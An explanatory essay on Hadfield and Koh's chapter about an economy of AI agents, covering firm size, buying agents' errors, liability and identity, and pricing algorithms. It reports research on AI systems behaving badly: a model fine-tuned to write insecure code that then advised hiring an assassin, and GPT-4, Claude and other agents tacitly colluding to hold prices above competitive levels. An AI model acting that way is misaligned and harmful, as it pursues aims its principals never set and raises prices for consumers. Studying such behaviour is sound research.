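# Andrew Koh and Gillian Hadfield on markets where AI agents deal with each other

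## Who Koh and Hadfield are, and what they ask about an economy of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, then plans and carries out many steps, including transactions, with little supervision. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. A principal might ask an agent to find and buy a desk lamp, or give it $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million through an online shop within a few months. Hadfield and Koh (2025) take the second example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They ask what happens to prices, firms and legal institutions once many such agents buy, sell and negotiate, often with each other.

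Andrew Koh is an economic theorist who works on game theory and on information design, the study of how one party's choice of what to disclose influences what others do. Koh (2025) wrote a doctoral dissertation at MIT for a committee of Stephen Morris, Drew Fudenberg and Daron Acemoglu, and held a 2023 winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Welcomes 26 New Full-Time Faculty* (2026) lists Koh as an assistant professor of economics from autumn 2026. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue for capping how fast firms may scale up an uncertain technology. Gillian Hadfield holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University and works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google. Hadfield has a doctorate in economics and a law degree, both from Stanford (Johns Hopkins University,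 *Gillian K. Hadfield*).

Hadfield and Koh dated the first version of their chapter 6 September 2025 and a revision 16 December 2025. The chapter is the fifth of sixteen studies in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek (2026) edited the volume, and the University of Chicago Press set 21 September 2026 as the date for the hardback. The NBER cites the chapter as Hadfield and Koh (2025). The chapter surveys open questions, with the stated aim of stimulating research. It contains no new model or experiment, so Hadfield and Koh's statements about what might happen are conjectures.

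Some of those conjectures concern firms. Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not produce everything, and many of their answers depend on human limits: people pass on information slowly, and most would rather not work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents share information almost instantly and may need no supervision, so Hadfield and Koh think that firms could grow much larger. They cite a model by Jun Chen, Matthew Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs abruptly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that span many industries. They also worry that if thousands of firms run copies of the same agent, the firms will make the same mistakes at the same time, and those mistakes will not average out.

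### Surplus, equilibrium and the competitive benchmark

Their questions about markets rest on basic price theory. Suppose a desk lamp costs a shop $30 to supply and is worth $50 to a buyer. The $20 difference is the surplus from the sale, and the price determines how they split it. At $42, the buyer gets $8 and the shop gets $12. A different price would split the $20 differently, but if they fail to trade, the $20 is lost.

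Suppose two shops, A and B, sell to ten such buyers, each of whom takes the cheaper lamp. If both shops charge $50, each sells five lamps and earns $100. But A could charge $49, sell all ten lamps and earn $190, and B could respond by charging $48. A common price of $50 is therefore not an equilibrium, which is a situation where no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Undercutting stops being profitable only when the price has fallen to $30, because a shop that then charged less would lose money and one that charged more would lose every customer.

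That $30 is the competitive benchmark in this market, the price sellers would charge if each maximised its profit in the current round and ignored later ones. In most real markets the benchmark is above cost, because a shop with a distinctive product or a convenient location can raise its price a little and keep some of its customers.

Hadfield and Koh see several ways AI agents could disrupt markets. Buying agents can distort prices if they misjudge what their principals want, pricing agents can keep prices above the benchmark, and bargaining agents can destroy surplus by failing to agree.

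### Why the authors refuse to relabel

The easiest way to study such an economy would be to keep the existing economic models and replace "consumer" or "firm" with "AI agent", and there is a fair case for doing so. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which large language models, the text-trained systems on which today's agents run, behaved like expected-utility maximisers. They chose as if they attached a value to each outcome, weighted it by its probability and took the option with the highest total. Their training text includes economics textbooks, and where they depart from textbook behaviour, they may show the same biases as people.

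Hadfield and Koh don't take this shortcut, partly because little is known about models' preferences and beliefs. Other researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences at all. In the first version of their paper, Hadfield and Koh added that few people had studied whether agents' beliefs are accurate, how agents revise them, or what agents believe about the beliefs of others. Findings about one generation of models also may not hold for the next.

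They also argue that markets can magnify small differences in behaviour. They give no worked example, but we can see the effect in the lamp market. Suppose nine of the ten buyers' agents compare prices and the tenth always takes the first shop listed, which is A. Shop A can now charge $50, sell one lamp and be sure of $20, so it will never go below $32, the price at which selling all ten lamps would earn the same $20. Shop B can then charge just under $32, sell to the other nine and earn almost $18. At the competitive benchmark the shops earned nothing. Now they take about $38 of the $200 total surplus. The tenth buyer can lose at most $20, so the rest comes from the other nine, who also pay more.

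Their last objection, and I think the weightiest for economists, is about what an agent is trying to do.

Developers train a model on text and then adjust it, often by rewarding the outputs they want, but no reward can cover every situation. Economists know the same problem from contracts between a principal and a human agent, which are always incomplete because nobody can list every contingency in advance along with the right response to each. Here the designer is the principal, the reward specification is the contract and the AI system is the agent. If a designer rewards a system for the number of customers it serves, it may hurry each customer away, because the reward doesn't account for that. A human clerk with an equally vague contract would fill much of the gap from shared norms, but an AI agent is not guaranteed to do so. Hadfield and Koh use "the alignment problem" to mean that an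 AI agent can be an excellent optimiser while nobody is sure what it optimises.

Koh and Hadfield's example is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write security holes into code that users had requested. After that training, the model also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which it had not done before. Such results weaken the case for relabelling even if models do maximise expected utility, because tests of that property check whether an agent's choices are consistent, and an agent can consistently pursue the wrong aim.

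### What newer tests of economic rationality show

In the first version, Hadfield and Koh also argued, more bluntly, that models were bad at economics. They reported that the top model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on strategic reasoning. The test came from *STEER*, in which Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) broke rational decision-making into many small elements and scored 14 models on them. The December revision omits the scores, which are now out of date.

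Later models do well on transitivity, the consistency rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. But the models broke another rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option to a menu should not change how the existing options rank. All but one of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, also leaned somewhat towards whichever option came first, a milder form of the habit that cost the lamp buyers $38.

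Models do not choose much like people either. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared decisions between risky options and found that leading models fell into two clusters, one of reasoning models and one of mostly conversational models. Of these models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a model runs a coffee roaster in a simulated economy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400, while the next best, Claude Opus 5.5, made about a third as much. Three of the eight models earned no more than a roaster that followed simple rules, and Sonnet earned only about half of an optimistic estimate of the achievable income. A model's size is a poor predictor of its earnings. In *Market-Bench* (2026), which used older models, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, earned more than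 a model with 300 billion, and a Qwen model made no profit because it never produced a valid bid.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, come closest to testing the worry about objectives. In 4,500 runs, they had five AI engines choose a combination of working hours and income for a worker. Each option listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. When told to follow the displayed score, the engines picked the best option every time. When they had only a formula for the score, their rankings matched it much less well, and when they had only the component figures, their rankings hardly matched it at all. When given conflicting objectives, the engines chose differently from one another. Claude mostly kept to the highest score, GLM mostly moved to lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly moved to higher ones, and Qwen moved in both directions.

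AI agents now follow stated objectives well, at least in a laboratory, but they are still weak at working out objectives that the principal has left implicit, and most shoppers leave a good deal implicit.

### Identity, liability and licensing

If agents will sometimes do what nobody intended, the people who trade with them need to know whom to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is a legal construct. The Qin imposed surnames on their subjects in the fourth century BCE, partly to tax them. In Athens only a citizen could own land or go to court to enforce a contract, and citizenship required registration. Firms today must register with a state to sue in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent, and they would still need one if they were better aligned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Hadfield co-wrote, argues that alignment techniques do not assure the other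 side of a deal that some human will answer for an illegal act.

One remedy is to require an identified person or firm to register each agent that enters into contracts and to answer for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. Even strict product liability, under which a maker can owe damages without having been careless, has exceptions for unforeseeable use. The law of agency further limits a principal's responsibility to acts within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. Unlike an employee told to buy lamps, an AI agent told to make $1 million has hardly any clear remit, and Hadfield and Koh think it is unclear whether users will have reliable technical means of setting one. Lawmakers could hold principals liable for everything anyway, but principals would then pay for some harms that only the developer could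 have prevented.

The other remedy is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, so that others can sue it in its own name. This helps a victim only if the agent holds assets that a court can seize. An agent with $5,000 that does $50,000 of damage can repay only a tenth of the loss, and a principal who expects this has a reason to use the agent for risky tasks. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that people could escape liability by shifting it to agents, and they are not convinced that personhood is necessary, given existing tort, property and company law. Legislators are nevertheless considering it. As of August 2026, the Argentine Congress was considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies that humans own and agents run, and Delaware had introduced a similar one in July.

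Hadfield and colleagues describe a design for identifying AI agents that came from a workshop held in August 2026. A third-party registry would tie each agent to a responsible legal person and issue an identifier that works like a licence plate. The identifier would mean little on its own, but an injured party could ask the registry to trace it. Checks would become stricter as the stakes rise, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. One difficulty is that agents, unlike people, can split, multiply and merge, so the registry would have to track their lineage. Victims would know whom to sue, but courts would still have to decide whether that person should have foreseen what the agent did.

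Hadfield and Koh also expect governments to consider minimum standards for training and testing, and they suggest something like occupational licensing for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. To license agents, regulators would need to be able to evaluate them. Regulators can assess a car by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating a leading AI model also requires access to its training data and procedures. Developers keep those secret, and government and academic laboratories cannot afford to reproduce the models.

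### Kevin Bryan's comment

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, was the chapter's discussant and admires it. But Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, sets out to explain why AI agents will affect the economy much less than they could. Bryan ranks five challenges for anyone who wants to use one, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. explaining the task to the agent;
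2. ensuring that the agent actually tries to do it;
3. checking that it can still succeed once other people and agents respond;
4. getting it the information and help it needs from humans and other AI systems;
5. persuading partners, vendors, customers and regulators to permit what it does.

Bryan treats explanation and effort as technical problems and assumes, for the sake of argument, that they are solved. The remaining challenges depend on what Bryan calls architecture, meaning the reputations, management skills, informal understandings and laws that developed around older technology. A worker can try out a chatbot alone, but a car maker that wants an agent to source parts has to change far more. Its workers may hide how much a new part would raise their output, and colleagues whose careers depend on the agent's choice will try to influence it. Somebody may also have to sign a 20,000-page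 contract that no human can fully understand, and perhaps be liable for it.

Bryan draws a parallel with a farmer in 1885, who could easily have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a motor car for the trip to market. The larger gains came from the tractor and the electric water pump, which first required new ploughs, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Thirty years later, many of them had still not arrived. Bryan expects the benefits of AI agents to lag behind their technical capability in the same way, "perhaps by many years".

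The parallel is stronger for organisations than for the assumption that precedes it. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that explaining the task, the easiest item on the list, is only partly solved. The items also depend on each other. A vendor may turn an agent away because nobody can vouch for what it is trying to do, in which case progress on alignment would also ease the problem of permission. Unlike a tractor, which could not build its own silo, coding agents can write some of the software that a reorganised firm needs, so the delay could be shorter than the farmer's.

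AI agents have become more capable since Bryan wrote. Bryan cited a benchmark on which leading models could handle two-hour tasks by mid-2025, with the length of task doubling every seven months. In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that the speed at which agents pick up certain skills was doubling every three months. There is less evidence that people let agents trade for them. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare that web requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 81% of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping and 42% would let it shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. But neither web requests nor survey answers show that agents completed any purchases. Developers have built payment protocols for agents, but in August 2026 Hadfield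 and colleagues still found the infrastructure for identifying, tracking and controlling agents lacking. These figures are compatible with Bryan's forecast, but a proper test would need counts of completed sales and some measure of what the principals gained from them.

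## How buying agents change prices and welfare

Economists often judge a market against the first welfare theorem. It holds that every competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no reallocation of goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome can still be very unequal. According to Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, the theorem requires that everything that matters to people has a market and a price, that buyers and sellers take prices as given and have well-defined preferences, and that nobody's dealings affect others in ways that prices don't reflect.

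Real markets fall short partly because looking for a better price takes time. Suppose checking a second lamp shop takes $3 worth of a buyer's effort. The nearer shop can then charge almost $3 more than its rival and keep the customer. If an agent can check for a cent, that markup can be no more than a cent. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce search costs substantially, and the first version of their chapter describes this as a push towards the market in the theorem. But lower search costs don't address pollution or the lack of competition when only one firm sells a product.

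The theorem assumes that the person who chooses is the person whose welfare counts. Perrier points out that delegating to an AI system separates the two. The choice-preference gap is the difference between what an agent chooses and what its principal would want. Hadfield and Koh call it a "wedge" and consider it inevitable because instructions, like contracts, are always incomplete.

### When agents' mistakes cancel

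The gap causes two distortions. First, at given prices, an agent may buy a worse bundle of goods than its principal would have chosen, as if the principal had made a mistake. Second, the agents' purchases change prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. If many agents buy too much coffee, its price rises, growers plant more of it, and people who never used an agent pay more.

Hadfield and Koh note that this second distortion disappears if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and average zero. Suppose 10,000 principals each want 10 kilos of coffee a year at the going price, and each agent independently buys either 2 kilos too many or 2 kilos too few, with equal odds. Most of these errors offset each other. The typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of buyers, so it is 2 × √10,000 = 200 kilos, or 0.2% of the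 100,000 kilos wanted. The price barely moves, even though every principal ends up with the wrong amount. With only ten buyers, the typical error would be about 6% of the total.

If all 10,000 agents are copies of one model and make the same mistake at the same time, the total is off by 20,000 kilos, or 20%, and adding more buyers does not reduce that percentage. Even if only one buyer in ten uses that model and the others err independently, the typical error is about 2,000 kilos, ten times what it would be if all erred independently.

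The requirement that mistakes average zero applies to the quantities that agents buy, and unbiased estimates of value do not guarantee that it holds. Suppose every buyer values a lamp at $50 and the price is $52, so nobody should buy. If each agent misjudges the value by $5, with equal odds in either direction, about half will think the lamp is worth $55 and buy it. The other half cannot offset these purchases, because they cannot buy fewer than zero lamps.

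### How mistaken buyers can lower a price

Mistakes that don't cancel out can still help buyers as a group, because a seller with market power sets its price in response to demand. Hadfield and Koh take this point from *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024), which models persuasive advertising. In its opening example, a single seller with no costs faces many consumers who each want at most one unit. Their valuations, the most they would pay, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price p, a share 1 − p of consumers buys, so the seller earns p(1 − p). The seller earns the most, 1/4, at p = 1/2, where half the consumers buy. These buyers value the product at 3/4 on average, so their average gain is 1/4 and consumer surplus is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

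Now suppose a designer can raise any chosen consumer's willingness to pay, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. What the product is really worth to the consumer stays the same, so someone who values it at 0.10 and pays 0.27 loses 0.17. (Dai and Koh also study advertising that makes people enjoy a product more, but an agent's mistake has no such effect.)

A designer who wants to help consumers has to make a low price profitable enough for the seller to choose, and can do so by supplying extra customers at that price. The best plan is to find people who value the product at just below the target price and raise their willingness to pay to exactly that price. Raising it further would cost more and would tempt the seller to charge more.

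Dai and Koh find that the best price for consumers, after counting the cost of the manipulation, is about 0.27. The plan does not change how many people would pay 1/2, so the seller can always return to that price and earn 1/4. To earn as much at 0.27, the seller must sell to at least 0.25 / 0.27, or about 93%, of consumers. Only 73% would buy at that price without manipulation, so the designer has to recruit another 20%, whose valuations lie between about 0.07 and 0.27. Lowering the price to 0.25 would require every consumer to buy, including those who value the product at almost nothing.

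The half of consumers who would have bought anyway now save 0.23 each. Another 23%, with valuations between 0.27 and 0.50, can now buy at a gain. The recruited 20% pay, on average, about 0.10 more than the product is worth to them. Consumer surplus still doubles, to about 0.25, while the seller earns the same as before. Dai and Koh call such plans "necessarily regressive", because people with low valuations bear the cost of everyone else's discount.

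By contrast, a seller who controls the same technology charges about 0.82 and persuades consumers to pay it whenever persuading them costs less than the price. Everyone with a valuation above about 0.18 then buys, so most consumers buy at a loss. If the seller had to raise every valuation by the same amount, as a newspaper advertisement roughly does, the price would rise only to 4/7, or about 0.57. Most of the harm therefore comes from targeting, which an agent that knows its principal well is in a good position to do.

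The prices in this table come from Dai and Koh, and the other figures follow from their formulas. The surplus and revenue figures exclude the cost of the manipulation.

| Who controls the manipulation | Price | Share who buy | Share who buy at a loss | Consumer surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Seller, same increase for all | 0.57 | 57% | 14% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
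| Seller, targeted | 0.82 | 82% | 64% | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Designer acting for consumers, targeted | 0.27 | 93% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI agents whose choices depart from their principals' preferences and point out that the lower prices can outweigh the mistakes. Whether that happens depends on who controls the agent. If sellers pay the developer, the relevant price is 0.82.

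Even a developer who sides with consumers would have trouble keeping the price at 0.27. A principal who values the product at 0.15 would do better with an agent that refused to buy at that price. One person's refusal would not change the price, so everyone in the recruited group has a reason to switch agents, and if enough of them did, the seller would raise the price back to 1/2. The example also has only one seller. In the lamp market, where two shops competed, the agent that always bought from the first shop raised prices for everyone.

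### Recommendations that push prices down

An agent can also influence prices when it only gives advice. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023) studies an algorithm that knows a product's price and its value to the buyer, and either recommends the product or withholds it. The buyer learns of the product only through a recommendation. If prices are fixed, the best rule is to recommend the product whenever its value exceeds its price. If sellers set prices in response to the rule, one that is stricter at high prices and more lenient at low ones gives them a stronger reason to charge less.

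Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the best rule for the buyer, the agent never recommends a product priced above 0.50. At a price of 0.45, it recommends the product only if the value is at least 0.80. At 0.30, it recommends the product for any value above 0.20, even though the buyer loses money when the value is below 0.30. Every seller that stays in the market responds by charging 0.25 less than it would if the agent recommended every product worth more than its price. A seller with a cost of 0.20 cuts its price from 0.60 to 0.35. The buyer's average surplus doubles from 1/24 to 1/12, but sellers with costs above 0.50 no longer sell anything and some worthwhile trades disappear.

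Ichihashi and Smolin assume that the agent's recommendation rule is set in advance, that the seller knows it, and that the buyer can't get the product any other way. If the agent gave in and recommended a good product at a high price, the seller would have less reason to lower its price. Who controls the rule also matters, because the best rule for the seller recommends products so readily that the buyer is only just willing to follow the advice and gains nothing on average.

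### Matching people and copying machines

In some markets, such as those for therapists, employees or spouses, people choose mainly for fit and price matters little. An agent can help them only if it represents its principal accurately. The first version of the chapter discusses *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang 2025), which models each person as a point described by many traits. A person's best match is the nearest other person. An AI clone copies a person's traits with random errors, and a platform matches people whose clones are closest.

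Liang proves that if there are enough traits, meeting two people and choosing the better one gives a better expected match than searching an unlimited pool of clones. With many traits, few people are truly close, so the clone that looks closest does so mostly because of lucky errors. In a simulation with 10,000 clones, meeting two people did better once there were about 150 traits or more.

The result depends on all these traits mattering and on none being predictable from the others. In Liang's example with a single trait and small errors, a person has to meet 17 people to beat the clones. The advantage of two meetings over the clones is also tiny, because with 150 traits nearly everyone is about equally far away. On a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1, Liang's formulas give an average distance of 0.993 for a random person and 0.990 for the better of two.

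Hadfield and Koh also ask whether easier search could cause congestion. If 1,000 agents each contact the same ten highly rated therapists, each therapist receives 1,000 enquiries and has to turn most of them away. This congestion might cancel the gains from easier search even where clones are accurate, but Hadfield and Koh leave the question open.

The bleakest model in that first version concerns production. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), firms run machines whose software divides their output between new machines and goods for people. Each machine installs a copy of its own software on every machine it makes. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to people. Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. If nothing held them back, its descendants would multiply a millionfold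 in about 1,400 generations.

Prices can eliminate machines that make too many copies of themselves if buyers understand the software perfectly. Buyers then pay less for those machines, firms give them less electricity, and the variant dies out, so the welfare theorem holds. But if buyers see only noisy signals of how a machine performs, prices don't eliminate variants that copy themselves only slightly too much. A smaller error gives a machine a smaller advantage in copying itself, but the market's ability to penalise the error shrinks even faster. Ely and Szentes show that, however accurate these noisy signals are, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and human consumption is zero.

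That conclusion depends on imperfect transparency and on machines passing on their own software without anyone being able to correct it. Today, developers decide which model runs on which hardware. A firm could stop the inheritance by installing checked software on each new machine.

### Shared mistakes and market crashes

Correlated mistakes can destabilise markets as well as distort prices. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists who study cascading failures usually start with a full description of how participants learn and optimise, but nobody has one for AI agents. Their example of the danger is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which they say automated trading algorithms probably worsened. The crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, though prices soon recovered much of the loss.

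Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual transactions from that day and the three days before it. They describe a large automated programme that rapidly sold futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders, whose computers were the most active intermediaries in that market, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In a footnote to the first version, Hadfield and Koh add that these automated traders could bear less risk than traditional market makers and so could not absorb the selling. The crash is good evidence that automated traders may fail to cushion a shock, but weaker evidence for the worry about copied agents, because it could have happened without the traders sharing a model or a mistake.

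The experiment by Zhang and colleagues on working hours and income is more relevant to that worry, though it did not involve purchases. GLM and GPT-mini tended to shift the worker's income in opposite directions, so some of these shifts would cancel out if people used a mix of the two, whereas they would add up if everyone used GLM. Variety helps less when different models share a bias, such as the tendency to favour whichever option comes first. A shop could exploit that bias in many models at once by paying to be at the top of the list.

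## How pricing agents come to charge more than the competitive price

Sellers use agents too, and Hadfield and Koh find it remarkable that independent pricing algorithms have kept prices above the competitive price, both in laboratories and in a real market. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers do it without agreeing or communicating. It can happen because each seller expects its rivals to respond to a price cut, or because the algorithms stopped experimenting too early.

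### How the threat of a price war works

Suppose two shops each earn $50 a week while both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $80 that week. The rival then drops to the competitive price for good, and both earn $30 a week from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the shop that undercut gains $30 once and loses $20 in every later week.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a seller values next week's profit relative to this week's. Losing $20 in every later week costs 20d/(1 − d) in today's money. At d = 0.6 that is exactly $30, so restraint is worthwhile if d is at least 0.6. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for this minimum, which here is (80 − 50)/(80 − 30) = 0.6.

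Software makes the high price easier to keep because rivals can respond to a price cut sooner. With a weekly factor of 0.5, the future losses are worth only $20, so undercutting is profitable. If rivals can respond within a day, the daily factor is the seventh root of 0.5, or about 0.91. Daily profits are a seventh of weekly ones, but the threshold stays at 0.6 because it depends only on the ratios between profits. The same impatient shops can now keep the high price, because undercutting brings one day of extra sales instead of a week's.

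A rival can retaliate only against a price cut that it notices. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if a rival detects only half of all cuts. The threshold also rises with the number of sellers. In the lamp market, two shops charging $50 earn $100 each, and one that undercuts earns $190 once and nothing afterwards, so the threshold is 90/190, or 0.47. With five shops, each would earn only $40 at that price but could still earn $190 by undercutting, so the threshold is 0.79.

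Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory identifies which prices can last, but not which of them a learning program will reach.

### Learning to threaten, or failing to learn

In the best-known experiment, from 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had pricing programs compete using Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each possible price in each situation, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. After each period, it revises the estimate for the price it charged in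 that situation. In the version that Keppo and colleagues rebuilt, the new estimate is 85% of the old one plus 15% of the sum of the profit just earned and 0.95 times the highest estimate in the new situation.

Each unit in this market costs the sellers $1. The competitive benchmark for two sellers is $1.47, and a monopolist controlling both would charge $1.92. The programs settled on prices above the competitive benchmark. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that they had also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as the threat explanation predicts. But they learned very slowly. Training ends only when the programs' preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

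Hadfield and Koh stress a different explanation, in which algorithms explore too little and discard aggressive strategies too soon. Suppose a program in the two-shop example tries the low price once, in a week when its rival also tries it. It earns $30, ranks the low price below the high one, and never tries it again. Undercutting would have earned $80, and the rival might never have retaliated.

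Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin, who found that forcing algorithms to explore pushes prices towards the competitive price. They also cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose algorithms traded a financial asset. In their study, random noise sometimes made aggressive trading look unprofitable, and the algorithms all ended up trading cautiously.

Bichler and colleagues' results fit this account. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices, but when two UCB programs were paired, their prices stayed close to the highest allowed. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while those that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000.

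The right remedy depends on why the price is high. If threats hold it up, no seller gains by switching to a better algorithm, and a regulator can help by making price cuts harder to observe or slower to answer. If the cause is poor learning, hiding rivals' prices may make it worse. But a seller with a better algorithm could then undercut its rivals and earn $80, at least until they learned too, so competition between software suppliers might solve part of the problem. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also separates learned tit-for-tat from statistical mistakes, and considers whether regulators should restrict the algorithms that sellers may use. One way to tell the two causes apart is to force a program to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

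The main field study cannot show whether pricing programs charge more because they have learned to threaten each other or because they have failed to learn to undercut. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how margins changed after pricing software reached German petrol stations in 2017. According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

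### Language models and price wars

Q-learning programs take too long to train for most shops to use, but language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models in the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They could see both sellers' past prices but not the demand formula. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

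Prices consistently ended above the benchmark, but how far above depended on the wording of the instructions. Agents told not to undermine profitability earned profits close to the monopoly level, while agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged $1.69 on average.

The agents sometimes warned against price wars in their written plans. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. The new prices were about 4 cents higher on average.

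In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. Under the first wording, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. The estimates imply a response of about 2 cents if the first cut lasted. A response of that size would not deter a seller from cutting its price. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that permanently lowered its price from $1.80 to $1.70 would earn about 6% more even if its rival went down to $1.78. These responses are averages for ordinary price movements, however, and agents might react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut.

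Lee found similar reluctance in markets with four sellers. After the first 30 periods, agents running on Claude or Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. A seller that dropped from the monopoly price to $1.50 while the others kept theirs would have raised its profit by about 70%. Both explanations may therefore apply to language models, with agents holding back to avoid starting a price war and experimenting too little to discover that their rivals would seldom cut prices in response.

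The information an agent receives also seems to matter. Bichler and colleagues' agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so seeing rivals' prices may not explain the whole difference.

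### What happens when sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues tested differences between sellers one at a time, mostly with a DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and told each agent its discount factor. Two patient agents, with a factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, while two agents with a factor of 0, which should ignore the future, charged $1.47. Fish and colleagues saw no such effect when they told agents only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, so the instruction may need to be more explicit.

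| Sellers | Average price | Competitive benchmark | Price above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both patient | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| Two, one patient and one not | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Two, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Two, unequal model size | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three, all patient | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four, all patient | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five, all patient | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

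Keppo and colleagues report smaller increases than those in the table for three, four and five sellers (36%, 11% and 3%), because they compare every price with the two-seller benchmark. The benchmark falls as more sellers enter. Lee puts it at $1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The table applies the same demand formula to each number of sellers.

High prices were harder to keep with more than three sellers. Prices rose 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price with two sellers and all the way with three, but only about 42% of the way with four and about 26% with five. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but the lowest price among them was still about 15% above the competitive price at the end.

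Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but the evidence for this is mixed. When a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, prices ended 10% above the benchmark. That is about halfway between the 22% for two patient agents and zero for two impatient ones, as one would expect if each agent moved the price toward its own preferred level. The figure dropped to 7% when only one agent saw its rival's prices, but they didn't test a pair in which neither did, so the drop could come from the missing data rather than the inequality. Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered the price, though that pair took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupted collusion most clearly. Those pairs never settled, and their prices ended only 2% to 8% above the benchmark.

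### Unequal speed without collusion

Sellers can also end up charging high prices without colluding. According to Lee's summary, Brown and MacKay show that all sellers' prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. A slow seller knows that a fast one will respond to whatever it charges. If the slow seller cuts its price, it wins few customers because the fast seller cuts its price too. The slow seller does better to charge more and let the fast seller undercut it slightly.

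In the market used in these experiments, if a slow seller commits to a price and a fast seller replies with whatever price earns it the most, the slow seller charges about $1.63 and the fast one about $1.54. Both earn more than they would at the competitive price of $1.47, and the fast seller gains more. Neither has to make threats or misjudge the market for this to happen.

Keppo and colleagues found much the same behavior in a pair of agents with unequal data. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, and the better-informed agent settled at $1.55. Withholding data from one seller may therefore make it a price leader instead of restoring full competition.

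### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was $1.79, again about 22% above the benchmark.

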